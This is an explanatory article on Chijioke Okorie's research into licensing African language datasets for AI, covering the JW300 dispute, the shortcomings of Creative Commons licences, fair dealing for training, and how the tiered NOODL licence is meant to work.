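# Chijioke Okorie on who controls and benefits from African data used in AI

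## Okorie, African language datasets and open licences

Chijioke Okorie is an associate professor of private law at the University of Pretoria, South Africa, who writes on intellectual property and data law. Open AIR's profile *Chijioke Okorie* lists Okorie as founder and principal investigator of the Data Science Law Lab, a research group that produces legal and policy guidance on data science in Africa. The lab began in late 2022. Meta and the Mozilla Foundation have funded it, with Meta giving $50,000 for 14 months of research, according to the University of Pretoria's *‘If you don’t ask, the answer will always be no’*.

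Okorie studies who controls the data that African communities produce and who benefits when AI developers train systems on it. Okorie's collaborator Vukosi Marivate is a Pretoria data scientist who co-founded Masakhane, a research network for African languages, and the company Lelapa AI, as the World Economic Forum's profile *Vukosi Marivate* notes. *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright* (Okorie and Marivate, 2024) examines how open sharing can disadvantage the people who supply the data. *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025), written with Melissa Omino, a legal scholar at Strathmore University in Kenya, presents the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL), which places more obligations on users in rich countries than on users in developing ones. Okorie was the project's principal investigator,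 Omino was co-investigator, and Marivate gave input.

Their main examples come from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that works with human language in tasks such as translation and speech recognition. NLP systems learn from datasets, collections of data arranged for a purpose, such as sentences paired with their translations or recorded speech with transcripts.

### Many speakers, little data

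Africa has more than 2,000 living languages, several of them with tens of millions of speakers, and most have little presence online. In *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation*, Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues (2020) compared languages' speaker numbers with their number of articles on Wikipedia, a common source of training text. Zulu had 27.8 million speakers and 2,219 articles, Igbo had 27 million speakers and 1,487 articles, and Luo, also called Dholuo, had 4.2 million speakers and no articles. English had about six million articles.

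The newest figures are not much better. In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) found that 53 of the 341 languages active on Wikipedia are African, and that together they have less than 5% of its articles. In FineWeb2, a collection of over four billion non-English web documents that developers use to train language models, the African share is under 0.5%, compared with 13.3% for Russian. Most African languages have only a small part of these shares, because Egyptian Arabic on Wikipedia and Moroccan Arabic in FineWeb2 have far more content than any other African language.

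Colonial rule accounts for part of the shortage. According to *Ibom NLP* (2025), which introduces data for four Nigerian minority languages, colonial school systems encouraged only a few languages, which gained prestige over the rest. People who had no keyboard for their language, or little access to a computer, wrote little online. Because speakers found little to read, they had less reason to look, which in turn gave writers less reason to write. Few NLP researchers were in a position to break this cycle. Nekoto and colleagues report that five of the 2,695 institutional affiliations at the five major NLP conferences of 2018 were African.

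Some of the missing data is in the archives of institutions that are reluctant to release it. Okorie (2025), in *The fair dealing/fair use landscape for artificial intelligence innovation and computational research*, describes how Marivate's research group tried to get news content from South Africa's public broadcaster, the South African Broadcasting Corporation (SABC). The group wanted to label the material and train models to translate and classify news. After several years of requests, the SABC said it would grant a free licence if it kept ownership of the news content, any translations, and any labelled datasets with commercial potential. A former SABC board member suggested that staff may fear giving away something they could later sell, because the broadcaster gets about 80% of its income from commercial revenue and only 3% from the state.

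### Masakhane, Ghana NLP and KenCorpus

Researchers with little money and few archives to draw on began making their own data. Masakhane grew out of the 2019 Deep Learning Indaba, a gathering of African AI researchers, and *Masakhane* (2020) describes it as an open-source, continent-wide effort that runs online. It set no entry requirements, so a newcomer could join out of interest in a home language, learn to train a translation model from the network's tutorials, and later check its output with relatives. Over 400 people from at least 20 countries took part in the first year or so. Marivate now puts the number at more than 3,000, according to Qazini's *Vukosi Marivate Is Giving African Languages a Voice in the AI Revolution*.

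The early datasets were homemade. Nigerian members translated their own writing, including religious stories and undergraduate theses, into Yoruba and Igbo. A Namibian member held sessions with Damara speakers to collect phrases about traditional clothing, songs and prayers. In South Africa, a translator in parliament helped a technologist obtain parliamentary translations that were public in principle but hard to access because they sat behind internal tools.

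Ghana NLP does similar work on Ghanaian languages. Okorie and Marivate report that its translation app, Khaya, has thousands of users, and that the group charges for access to some of its tools but shares other resources openly. Such groups can both share openly and earn an income, which is one reason they find it hard to choose a licence.

KenCorpus began in 2021 as a joint project of Maseno University, the University of Nairobi and Africa Nazarene University. *Kencorpus* (Wanjawa, Wanzare and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers went to communities, schools, media organisations and publishers to gather material in Swahili, Dholuo and three dialects of Luhya. They collected 5.6 million words of text and 177 hours of speech, despite a short timetable and pandemic travel restrictions. A trial system for transcribing Swahili speech had a word error rate of about 19%. Okorie and Marivate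 write that the corpus had passed 500,000 downloads by 2024.

### The JW300 case

Translation models need parallel text, meaning the same sentences in two languages, and volunteers can produce only a limited amount. For many African languages, the largest supply came from the Jehovah's Witnesses. *JW300* (Agić and Vulić, 2019) presented a corpus collected from their website, jw.org, covering over 300 languages with about 100,000 parallel sentences per language pair. The paper's poster gives the main sources as two magazines, *Watchtower* and *Awake!*, though later accounts often describe the contents as Bible translations. The poster also lists the licence as "CC-BY-NC-SA-ish", but this loose reference to the Creative Commons licences is no substitute for permission from the copyright holder.

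Masakhane's members published 46 benchmarks, reference models against which others can measure their own, and trained most of them on JW300. The models translated from English into 39 African languages, among other pairs. On sentences from JW300 itself, the English-to-Luo model scored 34.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation that runs from 0 to 100. It scored 7.9 on sentences from TED talks, with corrections by human speakers as the reference. Because the two references differ, the size of the drop is only indicative. Nekoto and colleagues nevertheless concluded that JW300 scores generally overstated how good the models were. Even so, nothing of comparable size was available for many of these languages.

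As interest in the project grew, Masakhane sought legal advice from Strathmore's Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT). Omino was CIPIT's acting director at the time of a January 2023 conference in Pretoria on copyright and research. According to Teresa Hackett, of the library organisation Electronic Information for Libraries, the conference heard that CIPIT had found a copyright notice on the Jehovah's Witnesses' website expressly ruling out text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large bodies of material. CIPIT then asked for permission on Masakhane's behalf, and the Jehovah's Witnesses declined. Kathleen Siminyu, a Masakhane researcher, called the answer "a blatant no".

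Omino said that whether Masakhane could have used the dataset without permission depended on the country. A researcher in the United States might reasonably rely on fair use, a broad exception to copyright. Kenya has a narrower exception, fair dealing, which permits certain uses, such as research, without the owner's consent. According to Hackett, Ghana has no such exception. These differences made the legal position uncertain for a network with members across the continent. Masakhane stopped using the dataset, although the models it had already trained still exist.

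JW300 was already unavailable before the conference. *Multilingual Open Text Release 1* (2022) attributes this to its distributors' lack of permission from the copyright holders. Van Gassen (2026), in *Open but Incompatible*, adds that OPUS, a public collection of parallel texts, removed the corpus after a legal audit confirmed a breach of the website's terms of service. Okorie and Marivate write that the owner took the dataset out of "the public domain", which is true only in the loose sense that anyone had been able to download it, since it had never been free of copyright.

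CIPIT's *"AI for Good" Case 1* describes what followed as "a shift toward community-generated data". Replacement data came slowly and in small amounts at first. The Luo model had been trained on about 136,000 sentence pairs, while KenCorpus produced 13,400 translated sentences for Dholuo and Luhya together. MakerereNLP, a Masakhane project for East African languages, drew partly on voice recordings that people contributed for free. African Next Voices, with Gates Foundation funding, pays contributors and works through the KenCorpus universities in Kenya. Abdulmumin, Gwadabe and colleagues (2026), including Marivate, introduced AfriScience-MT, a parallel corpus of scientific text in six African languages.

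In these projects, African researchers made the data themselves, so other people might need their permission to use it, just as the researchers had needed someone else's permission for JW300. They had to decide on what terms to give that permission.

### What a licence does

A licence is a permission. Okorie and Omino take their definition from *Thomas v Sorrell*, a seventeenth-century English case in which the judge held that a licence transfers no property but "only makes an action lawful, which without it had been unlawful". The owner of a dataset therefore keeps their existing rights. The user gains a defence against a claim that would otherwise succeed, and may lose it by breaking the licence's conditions.

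Many licences are private agreements with a named user, like the one the SABC offered. A standard open licence lets anyone use a work on the same terms without asking first. Okorie and Omino call this a standard public open licence, or SPOL, and their main objection is that its terms are the same for everyone. Under such a licence, the owner usually offers the dataset as is, with no promise about its quality.

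The best-known open licences come from Creative Commons, a non-profit that designed them for creative works in general, though researchers now use them widely for data. Four of its options come up repeatedly in debates over African datasets. One of these, CC0, differs from the others because the owner gives up rights as far as the law allows instead of granting permission on conditions.

| Option | Must users give credit? | May they sell products? | Must they share adaptations? |
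|---|---|---|---|
| CC0 | No | Yes | No |
| CC BY (Attribution) | Yes | Yes | No |
| CC BY-SA (Attribution-ShareAlike) | Yes | Yes | Any they share must carry the same licence |
| CC BY-NC (Attribution-NonCommercial) | Yes | No, non-commercial use only | No |

Masakhane used CC BY for several of its projects, including MasakhaNER, a set of texts with labels for names of people and places. It used CC BY-SA for MakerereNLP. Okorie and Marivate point out that under that licence, a company may build a paid product from the recordings and sell it to the communities whose members gave their voices for free. The company may also hesitate to invest in improving the dataset, since competitors could use the improved version on the same terms.

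CC BY-NC lets the owner sell commercial permission separately. Okorie and Marivate doubt that this works well for data, which is hard to trace once it is in a model. Users are also often unsure what counts as "non-commercial". CC0 avoids both problems by imposing no conditions, but it may conflict with national law, because in parts of Europe authors cannot waive their moral rights, such as the right to object to distortion of their work.

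Researchers often have to combine datasets when each one is small, and the licences can conflict. Van Gassen, who audited more than twenty families of African-language corpora, points out that nobody can publish CC BY-SA and CC BY-NC material together as one dataset, because the first licence requires the combined work to stay open to commercial use and the second forbids it. Another Creative Commons condition, NoDerivatives, bars adapted versions, and van Gassen reads it as ruling out even splitting text into units for a model or adding labels. The licence stated for a dataset can also be unreliable. Van Gassen found that Tanzil was labelled CC BY but had a NoDerivatives clause, and that WAXAL's stated CC BY licence conflicted with its own documentation.

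### Which rights a dataset can carry

A dataset licence depends on an underlying right, and that right is sometimes disputed. The right usually claimed is copyright. Okorie explains that the copyright statutes of South Africa and Nigeria count compilations of data as literary works, and that courts require only some independent thought and effort, the "sweat of the brow" test. A researcher who selects and labels thousands of sentences could well meet this test, and would normally be the first owner of the copyright, with exceptions for commissioned work and work done for an employer.

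Some lawyers object that the test for databases should be creativity rather than effort, because an effort test can give one party control over plain information that the public has an interest in using. Okorie sees merit in this argument but does not try to settle the question, and claims only that copyright in a labelled dataset is possible.

Copyright in a dataset does not remove existing rights in the material used to make it. South African and Nigerian law can protect a new work even if its maker infringed someone else's copyright in producing it. A compiler could therefore own a dataset and still be unable to give users all the permission they need. A voice recording may also count as personal information about the speaker, whose privacy rights are separate from the compiler's copyright.

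Where a dataset has no copyright protection, Okorie and Omino point to contract, confidentiality and technical access controls as other grounds for a licence. These suit a dataset shared with known users better than one that anybody can download. A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it, and someone who gets a copy elsewhere may not have done so. Confidentiality protects information only while it stays confidential. Doubt about the legal basis for a licence matters much more to an owner who wants something in return than to one who chooses CC0 and wants no control, because a user who needs no permission has no legal reason to meet the licence's conditions.

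## Okorie's case against giving every user the same terms

### What contributors can lose when data is open

Okorie and Marivate credit open sharing with easing the shortage of African language data and helping Masakhane, Ghana NLP and KenCorpus grow, but they worry that the people who supplied the data can lose their say over its use. Because users don't have to ask first, nobody has to discuss who owns the material, what is private, or who may sell things made from it.

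They quote an Igbo saying, *wete wete ka nma n'akpa onye ozo*, which means that it is easy to say "bring, bring" when the things are in someone else's bag. In their account, institutions in rich countries have led the discussion of responsible AI and made openness a condition of including everyone else, while the data belongs to African communities. In a note, they add that people who join a meeting late tend to accept its agenda, because objecting may make them look as if they want to destroy the progress already made.

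The people with a stake in the data also disagree among themselves. Researchers mostly want to copy, adapt and share data, with credit. A broadcaster or news company may give free access if it can still sell commercial rights. People whose stories and customs are in the data may object to commercial products only if they cannot afford to buy them. Okorie and Marivate think a single open licence can easily suit one of these groups at the expense of another.

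Okorie and Marivate's main example is MakerereNLP, whose speakers may have to pay for products made from the recordings they donated. Under the dataset's CC BY-SA licence, a company would not have to consult them or give them a discount. Okorie and Marivate present this as something the licence permits and name no company that has done it.

The example combines a complaint about money with one about control. A payment or a discount could settle the complaint about money. Control is harder to restore, because any public licence gives permission in advance to people the owner may never meet. The owner is also usually the researcher or institution that compiled the dataset, rather than the recorded speakers. Whatever the licence, the speakers have a say only if the compiler consults them before choosing it.

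Okorie and Marivate expect law reform to be slow. They suggest that dataset owners use contracts in the meantime, adjusting the terms of existing open licences to suit their own circumstances.

### From equal terms to unequal gains

Okorie and Omino develop the complaint into a general argument about standard open licences. Its steps are roughly these:

1. A developer needs more than data to build an AI product. It also needs computing power, software, good internet connections, institutional support and capital.
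2. Developers in rich countries usually have more of these resources than developers in Africa.
3. A standard open licence gives both groups the same permission on the same conditions. The owner can choose conditions such as attribution or share-alike, but cannot ask more of some users than of others.
4. The better-resourced developer can therefore turn the same dataset into a product sooner, and gains more from it.
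5. The people who made the dataset may have to pay for that product or go without it, while their own project is still applying for grants.
6. It is unjust to treat people in unequal positions as if they were in the same position, so a licence should ask more of better-resourced users.

Okorie and Omino call this injustice "inequity". They see it as an unintended by-product of making open licences simple enough for any creator to use without a lawyer.

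The first three steps are hard to dispute. The fourth assumes that a large developer wants to make products for speakers of these languages, but Okorie and Marivate describe an industry that has mostly sidelined those languages. Where no company is interested, equal terms do the community little harm, though a licence chosen today will still apply if a company becomes interested later.

The move from the fifth step to the sixth is more contentious. A Kenyan university loses no access to a dataset when a foreign company downloads the same files, so unequal gains do not show that anyone is worse off than if the dataset had stayed closed. Okorie and Omino's article contains elements of two possible replies. One is that a dominant company's product can take the market that a local product would have served. The other is that contributors deserve a share of what others earn from their work, even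 if they have lost nothing. The first reply supports a condition restricting sales in African markets, while the second supports asking for a return on profitable use anywhere.

Licences also did not cause the shortage of computers and capital in the second step. Better terms could compensate for that shortage, or reduce it a little if the user provides computing access or joint work in return. Okorie and Omino acknowledge that licensing is only one way to address wider inequities in AI.

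### The translation tool and the Mkulima dataset

Okorie and Omino illustrate the argument with two vignettes. In the first, Kelebogile makes videos in Setswana about indigenous plants, on a laptop that keeps changing Setswana words into English ones. Omphile, a linguist, is helping a startup build a Sesotho language model but has too little labelled text. Katlego is translating a story about local innovation into Setswana for an international news agency. The three join Masana, a data scientist who also runs a startup, and with collaborators in several countries they spend months labelling text in 20 African languages. They contribute their own time and money, and the Akunnaonye Fund gives them a grant. The fund then applies CC0 to the resulting dataset.

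Soon afterwards, a global technology company uses the dataset to build a translation tool. The company charges more for it than local schools, community centres and Masana's startup can afford, and the contributors feel betrayed.

The dataset is still free to everyone, including Masana, whose startup lacks the means to build a competing tool. Under CC BY, the group would have received only a credit. CC BY-NC would have prevented the company from selling its tool without a separate agreement, but it would have restricted Masana's startup in the same way. The vignette supports Okorie and Omino most strongly here, because it shows that under the standard options the group cannot restrict the large company without also restricting the small one, unless it negotiates with each of them separately.

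The second vignette is about income. Nthenya, a Kenyan data scientist, and Lungati, a computer scientist, start Mkulima, a project to help farmers predict yields and use fertiliser well. They train members of farming cooperatives to photograph crops with a mobile app and record details in their own language. The project then labels the images with information about plant health, soil and farming practices. A grant covers the first few years, after which the project has to support itself.

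None of the licences they consider fits that plan. A Creative Commons licence that bars both commercial use and adaptation would protect the farmers from Kelebogile's experience, but it would stop other people from improving the dataset and, Nthenya and Lungati fear, from building tools with it. The Open Data Commons Attribution licence, which resembles CC BY, would let a company sell products made with the data as long as it gave credit. Neither licence would bring in money by itself. A Nigerian friend of Lungati's compares such choices to two knives in a poor man's house, one blunt with a handle and the other sharp without one.

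Nthenya and Lungati could use a non-commercial licence that allows adaptation and sell commercial permission separately. The vignette does not cover this option. Okorie and Marivate had doubted it because data is hard to trace once it is in a model. The same doubt applies to any licence with conditions, including one that places conditions only on rich users.

Okorie and Omino also warn that farm data can reveal land boundaries and expose farmers to land grabs. This danger is real, but it has little to do with unequal resources, because a neighbour or a local speculator could misuse the same information. Removing locations from the data before release would protect farmers better than asking more of foreign companies.

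Both vignettes draw on conversations that Okorie and Omino had between 2019 and 2024 with data scientists, linguists, startups and others at conferences, workshops and work dinners across Africa. The characters represent experiences that the two heard about. Neither story documents the conduct of a named company, so there is no product to examine and no price to compare with local incomes. The vignettes show how equal terms could lead to the result in the fifth step, and that people who make African datasets worry about it, but without a count of cases they cannot show that it is common.

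### The Blind SA judgment

Okorie and Omino turn to a South African case for the principle in the sixth step. The Copyright Act of 1978 required the copyright owner's permission to convert a book into braille or another accessible format. In *Blind SA v Minister of Trade, Industry and Competition and Others* (2022), the Constitutional Court held that this requirement was unconstitutional because it infringed the rights of people with visual and print disabilities. The requirement applied to everyone, but sighted people could read the ordinary edition without converting it.

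In the passages that Okorie and Omino quote, the court said that the law could not apply the requirement "as if all persons who need access to literary works are similarly situated". It reasoned that avoiding unfair discrimination sometimes means giving everyone the same entitlements, but that at other times the state has to treat some people differently or more favourably. Okorie and Marivate had quoted the same reasoning in 2024. Okorie and Omino apply it to datasets by replacing disability with a lack of the infrastructure needed for AI, and conclude that licences must take account of this difference.

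The analogy is weaker than this substitution suggests. The court lifted a restriction on a disadvantaged group and placed no new duty on sighted readers, whereas Okorie would leave the disadvantaged group's access much as it is and add a duty for the advantaged group. There is little alternative under an open licence, because African users already have permission and hardly any restriction remains to be lifted. The burden in *Blind SA* fell on copyright owners, who lost the power to refuse, while Okorie's proposal would benefit owners and burden well-resourced users.

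The cause of the hardship is also different. Copyright law restricted the making of braille copies for blind readers, so changing the law removed that obstacle. A Nigerian startup with a CC BY dataset already has legal permission to use it but lacks computing power. A duty on foreign companies helps the startup only if the startup gets something useful from it.

The judgment also does not require anyone to write a tiered licence. It concerned legislation and the state's constitutional duties, whereas a dataset owner makes a private choice about who may use the data and on what terms. Owners can offer different terms to different users without a constitutional ruling.

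The idea that equal terms are not automatically fair carries over to licences. If a rule affects two groups very differently, wording it identically for both does not make it fair, and treating them differently may be fairer. This answers the criticism that a licence must treat all users alike to be just. It does not settle how much more the better-resourced users should give, or whether a user's country is a good measure of their resources.

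### Funders who choose the licence

In the translation-tool vignette, the fund decides to use CC0, not the people who did the labelling. Okorie and Marivate describe similar pressure in practice, writing that many parties demand a licence that does not hinder commercial development. Non-commercial and share-alike licences do not meet that demand, and attribution can be awkward where naming the source of personal data raises privacy concerns. That leaves only licences without restrictions, so researchers have no real choice even when they seem free to choose.

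Marivate took this up at a workshop that Creative Commons, CIPIT and Okorie's Data Science Law Lab held in July 2025. According to CIPIT's *Whose Words, Whose Rights*, Marivate said that funders who require openness can undermine a project's sustainability if they do not also consider how people collect the data and who can use it. Okorie led a discussion of how CC BY and similar licences can perpetuate extraction, in which others earn money from a community's data and the community gets little back. Sarah Pearson of Creative Commons opened the workshop by assessing the organisation's licences, and participants noted that CC BY and CC0 predate concerns about machine learning and do not address privacy or economic reciprocity.

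Funders at the workshop replied that the proposed alternatives still had practical problems. Terms that each community sets for itself are hard to apply at scale and may create bureaucracy. A funder also has a legitimate interest in wide reuse, since it pays for a dataset once and may want as many people as possible to benefit.

Okorie and Omino ask funders to let grantees choose from a range of open licences rather than specify one in the grant contract. They would like NOODL to be in that range but do not ask funders to require it. This proposal is much easier to justify than the full argument about inequity. Mkulima's founders have to earn an income after the grant ends, and a funder that sets this goal but also requires CC0 removes one way of meeting it.

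### Public broadcasters' data and fair dealing

In the article on fair dealing, Okorie considers African researchers as users of other people's material. Okorie argues that Marivate's group did not need the licence the SABC had offered, and that other researchers at public institutions in South Africa and Nigeria do not need one either to train language models on public broadcasters' news.

In South Africa and Nigeria, fair dealing requires a use to have a permitted purpose and to be fair. South Africa's Act has a closed list of purposes that includes research. Nigeria's Copyright Act of 2022 has a longer, open-ended list, but its entry for research covers only non-commercial research. No court in either country has decided what "research" means here, so Okorie relies on Canadian cases, which judges in both countries may find persuasive but generally do not have to follow. In one, the Canadian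 Supreme Court counted listening to song previews before buying music as research. Training a language model at a public university would easily count as research by that standard.

On fairness, Okorie goes through four main factors:

- **Purpose and character of the use.** The researchers want to support languages that have little data, and they turn news into labelled text that nobody would read as news.
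- **Nature of the work.** News in African languages is largely factual and deserves wide circulation.
- **Amount used.** Training usually involves copying whole works, which would normally count against the user. Okorie gives this little weight because the research cannot be done otherwise.
- **Effect on the market.** A labelled dataset does not replace a broadcast. The SABC could lose licence fees, but Okorie argues that a public broadcaster should not pursue that income at the expense of research.

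The argument is stronger for written news than for recordings. Okorie summarises the South African Act as allowing fair dealing for research with literary works and broadcasts, while the exceptions for sound recordings and films cover only criticism, review and news reporting. Marivate's group wanted audio and video as well as text, and Okorie says the audio and video could count as sound recordings and films. Okorie nevertheless reaches the same conclusion for all of the SABC's news content.

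Okorie tells a broadcaster that researchers need no licence, and tells communities to attach conditions to their licences. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the parties differ. The SABC is a public body with a legal duty to serve speakers of South Africa's languages, and the researchers work for a public university. In the vignettes, volunteers supply the data and a company sells the product. Okorie also advises researchers who rely on fair dealing to acknowledge their sources, warn users about the limits of the data, and release the resulting datasets under licences that allow non-commercial research. One could reasonably hold that public researchers should have easy access to public data and that companies should give something back for community data.

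The law does not separate the cases so clearly, because fair dealing depends mainly on the use and has no general exemption for works that communities own. If training a model for research is fair dealing with the SABC's news, a university may be able to train one on a community's dataset without accepting the copyright conditions in its licence. The community could reasonably reply that its dataset, unlike a news broadcast, exists to train models, so unlicensed training would damage its main market. A court might therefore find the same kind of research fair when it uses the SABC's news but unfair when it uses the community's dataset.

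Commercial developers can also use some of Okorie's reasoning. To show that training serves a new purpose, Okorie cites *Bartz v Anthropic*, in which a US court called an AI company's training on books "quintessentially transformative". A company that trains on African datasets in the United States could cite the same decision to argue that it needs no licence and so has no licence obligations. Nigeria's limit to non-commercial research gives communities there more protection. South Africa's Act has no such limit, although Okorie expects commercial research to be harder to justify under the fairness test.

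The research group's proposal to the SABC promised a "permissive licence". Okorie treats this as a safeguard that would limit the data to research, but the term usually means a licence with few restrictions. Okorie also recommends releasing datasets under non-commercial licences, although Okorie and Marivate had found that type of licence doubtful for data.

### The Copyright Amendment Bill

South Africa's Copyright Amendment Bill would replace fair dealing with fair use, which has an open-ended list of permitted purposes. Okorie thinks this would strengthen the researchers' position. Parliament passed the Bill in 2024, but President Cyril Ramaphosa referred it to the Constitutional Court instead of signing it. On 26 June 2026, the court upheld the fair use clause against the president's objections and struck down five subsections on copying for education, according to its *Post Judgment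 Media Summary* (2026).

The Bill is still not law. SAMRO (2026), a South African music rights organisation, confirmed after the ruling that the 1978 Act remained in force. In October, Broughton (2026) reported in *Blind SA Takes Minister to Court Over Access to World Libraries* that Blind SA's chief executive believed the next step was up to the trade and industry minister, who had yet to decide what to put before Parliament. For now, Okorie's argument has to succeed under the older, narrower exception.

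The ruling may also affect what communities can ask of companies. Adams & Adams' *Constitutional Court Delivers Landmark but Incomplete Copyright Ruling* argues that the fair use clause, as the court read it, is too narrow to cover mass copying for commercial AI systems whose output competes with the original works. The firm acted for one of the parties that made submissions in the case, and it acknowledges that the judgment does not discuss generative AI. Even if the firm is right, its reading may not help the owner of a language dataset much. A translation tool is not an obvious substitute for the sentences it was trained on, so the owner would probably have to argue that it lost licence fees.

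## How the NOODL licence works

NOODL is a single document that sets out the unequal terms Okorie argues for. Okorie and Omino wanted it to be as simple to use as a standard open licence, so an owner attaches one text to a dataset and each user looks up the conditions that apply to them.

### From a Mozilla award to Dakar

In March 2024, Mozilla's Data Futures Lab chose Okorie's project as one of five to fund from more than 250 applications. The University of Pretoria's *Data Futures Lab welcomes 2024 Infrastructure Fund awardees* (2024) reports that the award was worth up to $50,000 and that Okorie was the only recipient from Africa. The project was to create a set of licences that would keep data open but let the people who supplied it confirm or withdraw consent, receive credit and share in the benefits. Meta and a University of Pretoria research grant also supported the work.

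Okorie's lab drafted the licence with CIPIT, Marivate's research group at Pretoria and people who make African datasets. *The Esethu Framework* (2025), which presents a later African licence, credits Christiaan Lombard, Caroline Muchiri Wanjiru and Takudzwa Matekwe alongside Okorie, Omino and Marivate. Okorie's *It’s the NOODL License* (2025) describes long discussions with NLP researchers, funders and legal scholars. In one workshop, Okorie asked participants to choose a licence for a dataset project and found that many people in NLP were using open licences without fully understanding them.

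The lab and CIPIT launched NOODL on 6 September 2024 at a workshop they hosted during the Deep Learning Indaba in Dakar, according to CIPIT's *NOODL*. The name comes from the Igbo phrase "Nwulite Obodo", which Omino explains in a February 2025 talk, *The NOODL license*, as developing, raising or building the community.

### Who counts as a user from a developing country

CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* summarises the legal text section by section. The dataset provider is the person or organisation that grants the rights. The recipient is a person or organisation that is "a citizen and resident in a Developing Country" and agrees to the terms. The word can also cover people outside this definition, such as users in richer countries, who are subject to extra conditions.

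Other accounts use different tests to link a user to a country. Alek Tarkowski's Mozilla-commissioned report, *NOODL. An experiment in equitable data licensing* (2026), uses the user's location. Okorie and Omino write of users "in or from" Africa and developing nations. A Kenyan doctoral student in London would pass Okorie and Omino's test but fail Tarkowski's and CIPIT's. An American researcher living in Nairobi would fail only CIPIT's. Companies are harder to place because they have offices and a country of registration but no citizenship in the ordinary sense.

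The test for the country itself is clearer. Tarkowski reports that a country counts as "developing" unless the World Bank classes it as high-income. The World Bank (2026) revises its four income groups every 1 July, using gross national income per person in the previous calendar year. The current groups apply until the end of June 2027. For the year to June 2026, a country was high-income if its income per person was above $13,935.

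The World Bank classifies countries by income and publishes the list, so providers and users have little reason to dispute a country's status. But a country's average income is a poor guide to what a particular user can afford. ACPE's copy of the list, *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (2026), classes Estonia as a high-income country, so a volunteer language project in Tallinn would owe a benefit before using a NOODL dataset.

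A large AI company in China would owe nothing because China is still an upper-middle-income country in the 2026 classification, as *Mapped*, a summary by the Mexican university UDLAP, confirms. Tarkowski criticises this result because American and Chinese companies both hold much of the power in AI, so one would expect the same licence terms to apply to both. The exemption may not last, as Hindustan Times' *Why China Doesn’t Want to Join the Ranks of the World’s Developed Countries* (2026) reported in October that China was nearing high-income status.

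### What users in developing countries may do

Users in developing countries may use, modify and share the dataset without paying. CIPIT describes their permission as worldwide, royalty-free, non-exclusive, non-sublicensable and irrevocable. "Non-exclusive" means the provider can give the same rights to others. "Non-sublicensable" means users cannot grant permission themselves, so anyone who receives a copy from them gets the rights directly from the provider, on the same terms.

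The licence is "irrevocable", which means that the provider cannot withdraw it while the user keeps to the conditions. This is standard in open licensing, and a start-up would hesitate to build on data it could lose. But it makes it harder to meet the original aim of letting people withdraw consent. A speaker who regrets a recording could ask the provider to stop distributing it, but under the licence the provider cannot recall copies from users who have kept to the conditions.

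The licence does not cover patents, trademarks, or moral, publicity and privacy rights. The provider promises not to enforce its own moral, publicity and privacy rights against permitted uses, but this promise does not bind the people in the recordings, who keep theirs. As under other open licences, the provider offers the data as is and limits its liability.

In return, users accept three conditions:

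- **Attribution.** Anyone who shares the dataset or a modified version must keep the names and copyright notices that the provider supplied.
- **Share-alike.** Anyone who shares adapted material must do so under NOODL or a compatible licence with similar terms, and may not add restrictions.
- **Location.** Anyone who sends material to a richer country must first verify where the recipient is.

CIPIT gives two versions of the third condition. In its summary of the conditions, users must do a location check before export, which implies that export is possible. Elsewhere it writes that users in developing countries may distribute data only to one another, and on its project page it tells them to "keep data within developing nations". Perhaps the check exists so that users can send a recipient in a rich country to the provider to arrange a benefit. A cautious user would do that and let the provider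 hand over the data.

Either version makes ordinary publication difficult. A researcher in Kampala who corrects a dataset and uploads the new version to a public website has shared it with every country. To check where users are, the researcher would need a site that makes people register before they download.

### What users in richer countries owe

Users in high-income countries have the same duties to give credit and share alike, and must also provide a benefit before they use the data. Tarkowski explains that the provider, not the licence, sets the kind and size of the benefit. Okorie and Omino suggest money, access to computers, other human or physical resources, or joint work in which the people who made a dataset help build products from it.

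The duty to provide a benefit depends on the user's location, not profit. A professor in Toronto who wants the recordings to study vowels owes a benefit, just as a company does. The provider could ask for something small, such as a copy of the results, but the professor still has to find out what the provider wants and deliver it first. These users therefore lose the main convenience of an open licence, which is being able to use data without contacting the provider. Tarkowski considers the extra contact useful because it makes the community visible to the people who use its data.

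The licence doesn't specify the benefit, so a farming cooperative and a university can ask for different things, but their requests can also be vague. The data sheet for the first NOODL dataset, the Maseno Centre for Applied Artificial Intelligence's *DhoNam* (2025), says only that users from developed countries are "encouraged" to form partnerships that help contributors. A company could read that as optional, even though the licence calls for a benefit before use.

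Tarkowski adds that NOODL's creators expect communities to decide together what to ask for, but that the licence does not require this. The right to name the benefit belongs to the provider, which may be a university or a company rather than the speakers.

Omino described the tiers differently in the 2025 talk. African developers would get the data under CC0, users in other developing countries such as Brazil would get it under a Creative Commons licence, and a "multi-million dollar tech company" would have to negotiate. That version would favour Africans over Brazilians and take account of a company's wealth. In CIPIT's summary and the 2025 article, African and Brazilian users get the same conditions, including share-alike, and a company's terms depend on its location rather than its wealth. The talk is best taken as a rough description for a conference audience.

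### How permission ends

A user who breaks a condition loses the licence automatically, without notice from the provider. CIPIT writes that the user can regain it by correcting the violation within 30 days, but does not say when the 30 days begin. Creative Commons' current licences, on which NOODL builds, have a similar rule and count the 30 days from when the user discovers the violation. If NOODL works the same way, a company that trained a model before providing the required benefit could regain its licence by providing it within 30 days of discovering the violation.

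The licence also ends when a user's country stops counting as developing. Users there have five years to comply before they become liable for infringement. If the World Bank moved China into the high-income group in July 2027, a Chinese laboratory that already had a dataset could wait until July 2032 before providing a benefit. This delay protects a small firm whose own income may not have changed when its country is reclassified. For a large laboratory, five years is long enough to train and retire several generations of models. Someone who first downloads the data after the change has no earlier licence to lose, so they should probably owe the benefit at once, but CIPIT's summary does not settle this.

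### Whether African users may sell products at home

Published accounts differ on commercial use, the term that matters most to an African start-up. Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries who want to use a dataset commercially must do so "outside Africa and developing nations" and "cannot sell products or outputs from the datasets to the members of their community". On this account, a Nairobi company could sell a Luo speech app in Berlin but not in Kisumu.

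Tarkowski, writing about the legal text in April 2026, finds no general restriction on commercial use. In this reading, users in developing countries have permissive terms much like those of Creative Commons, and their only advantage is that users in high-income countries are asked to provide a benefit. *Mafoko* (2025), which presents South African terminology lists released under NOODL, is closer to Tarkowski's reading. It describes a duty to reinvest for commercial users from outside developing regions and mentions no limit on where Africans may sell.

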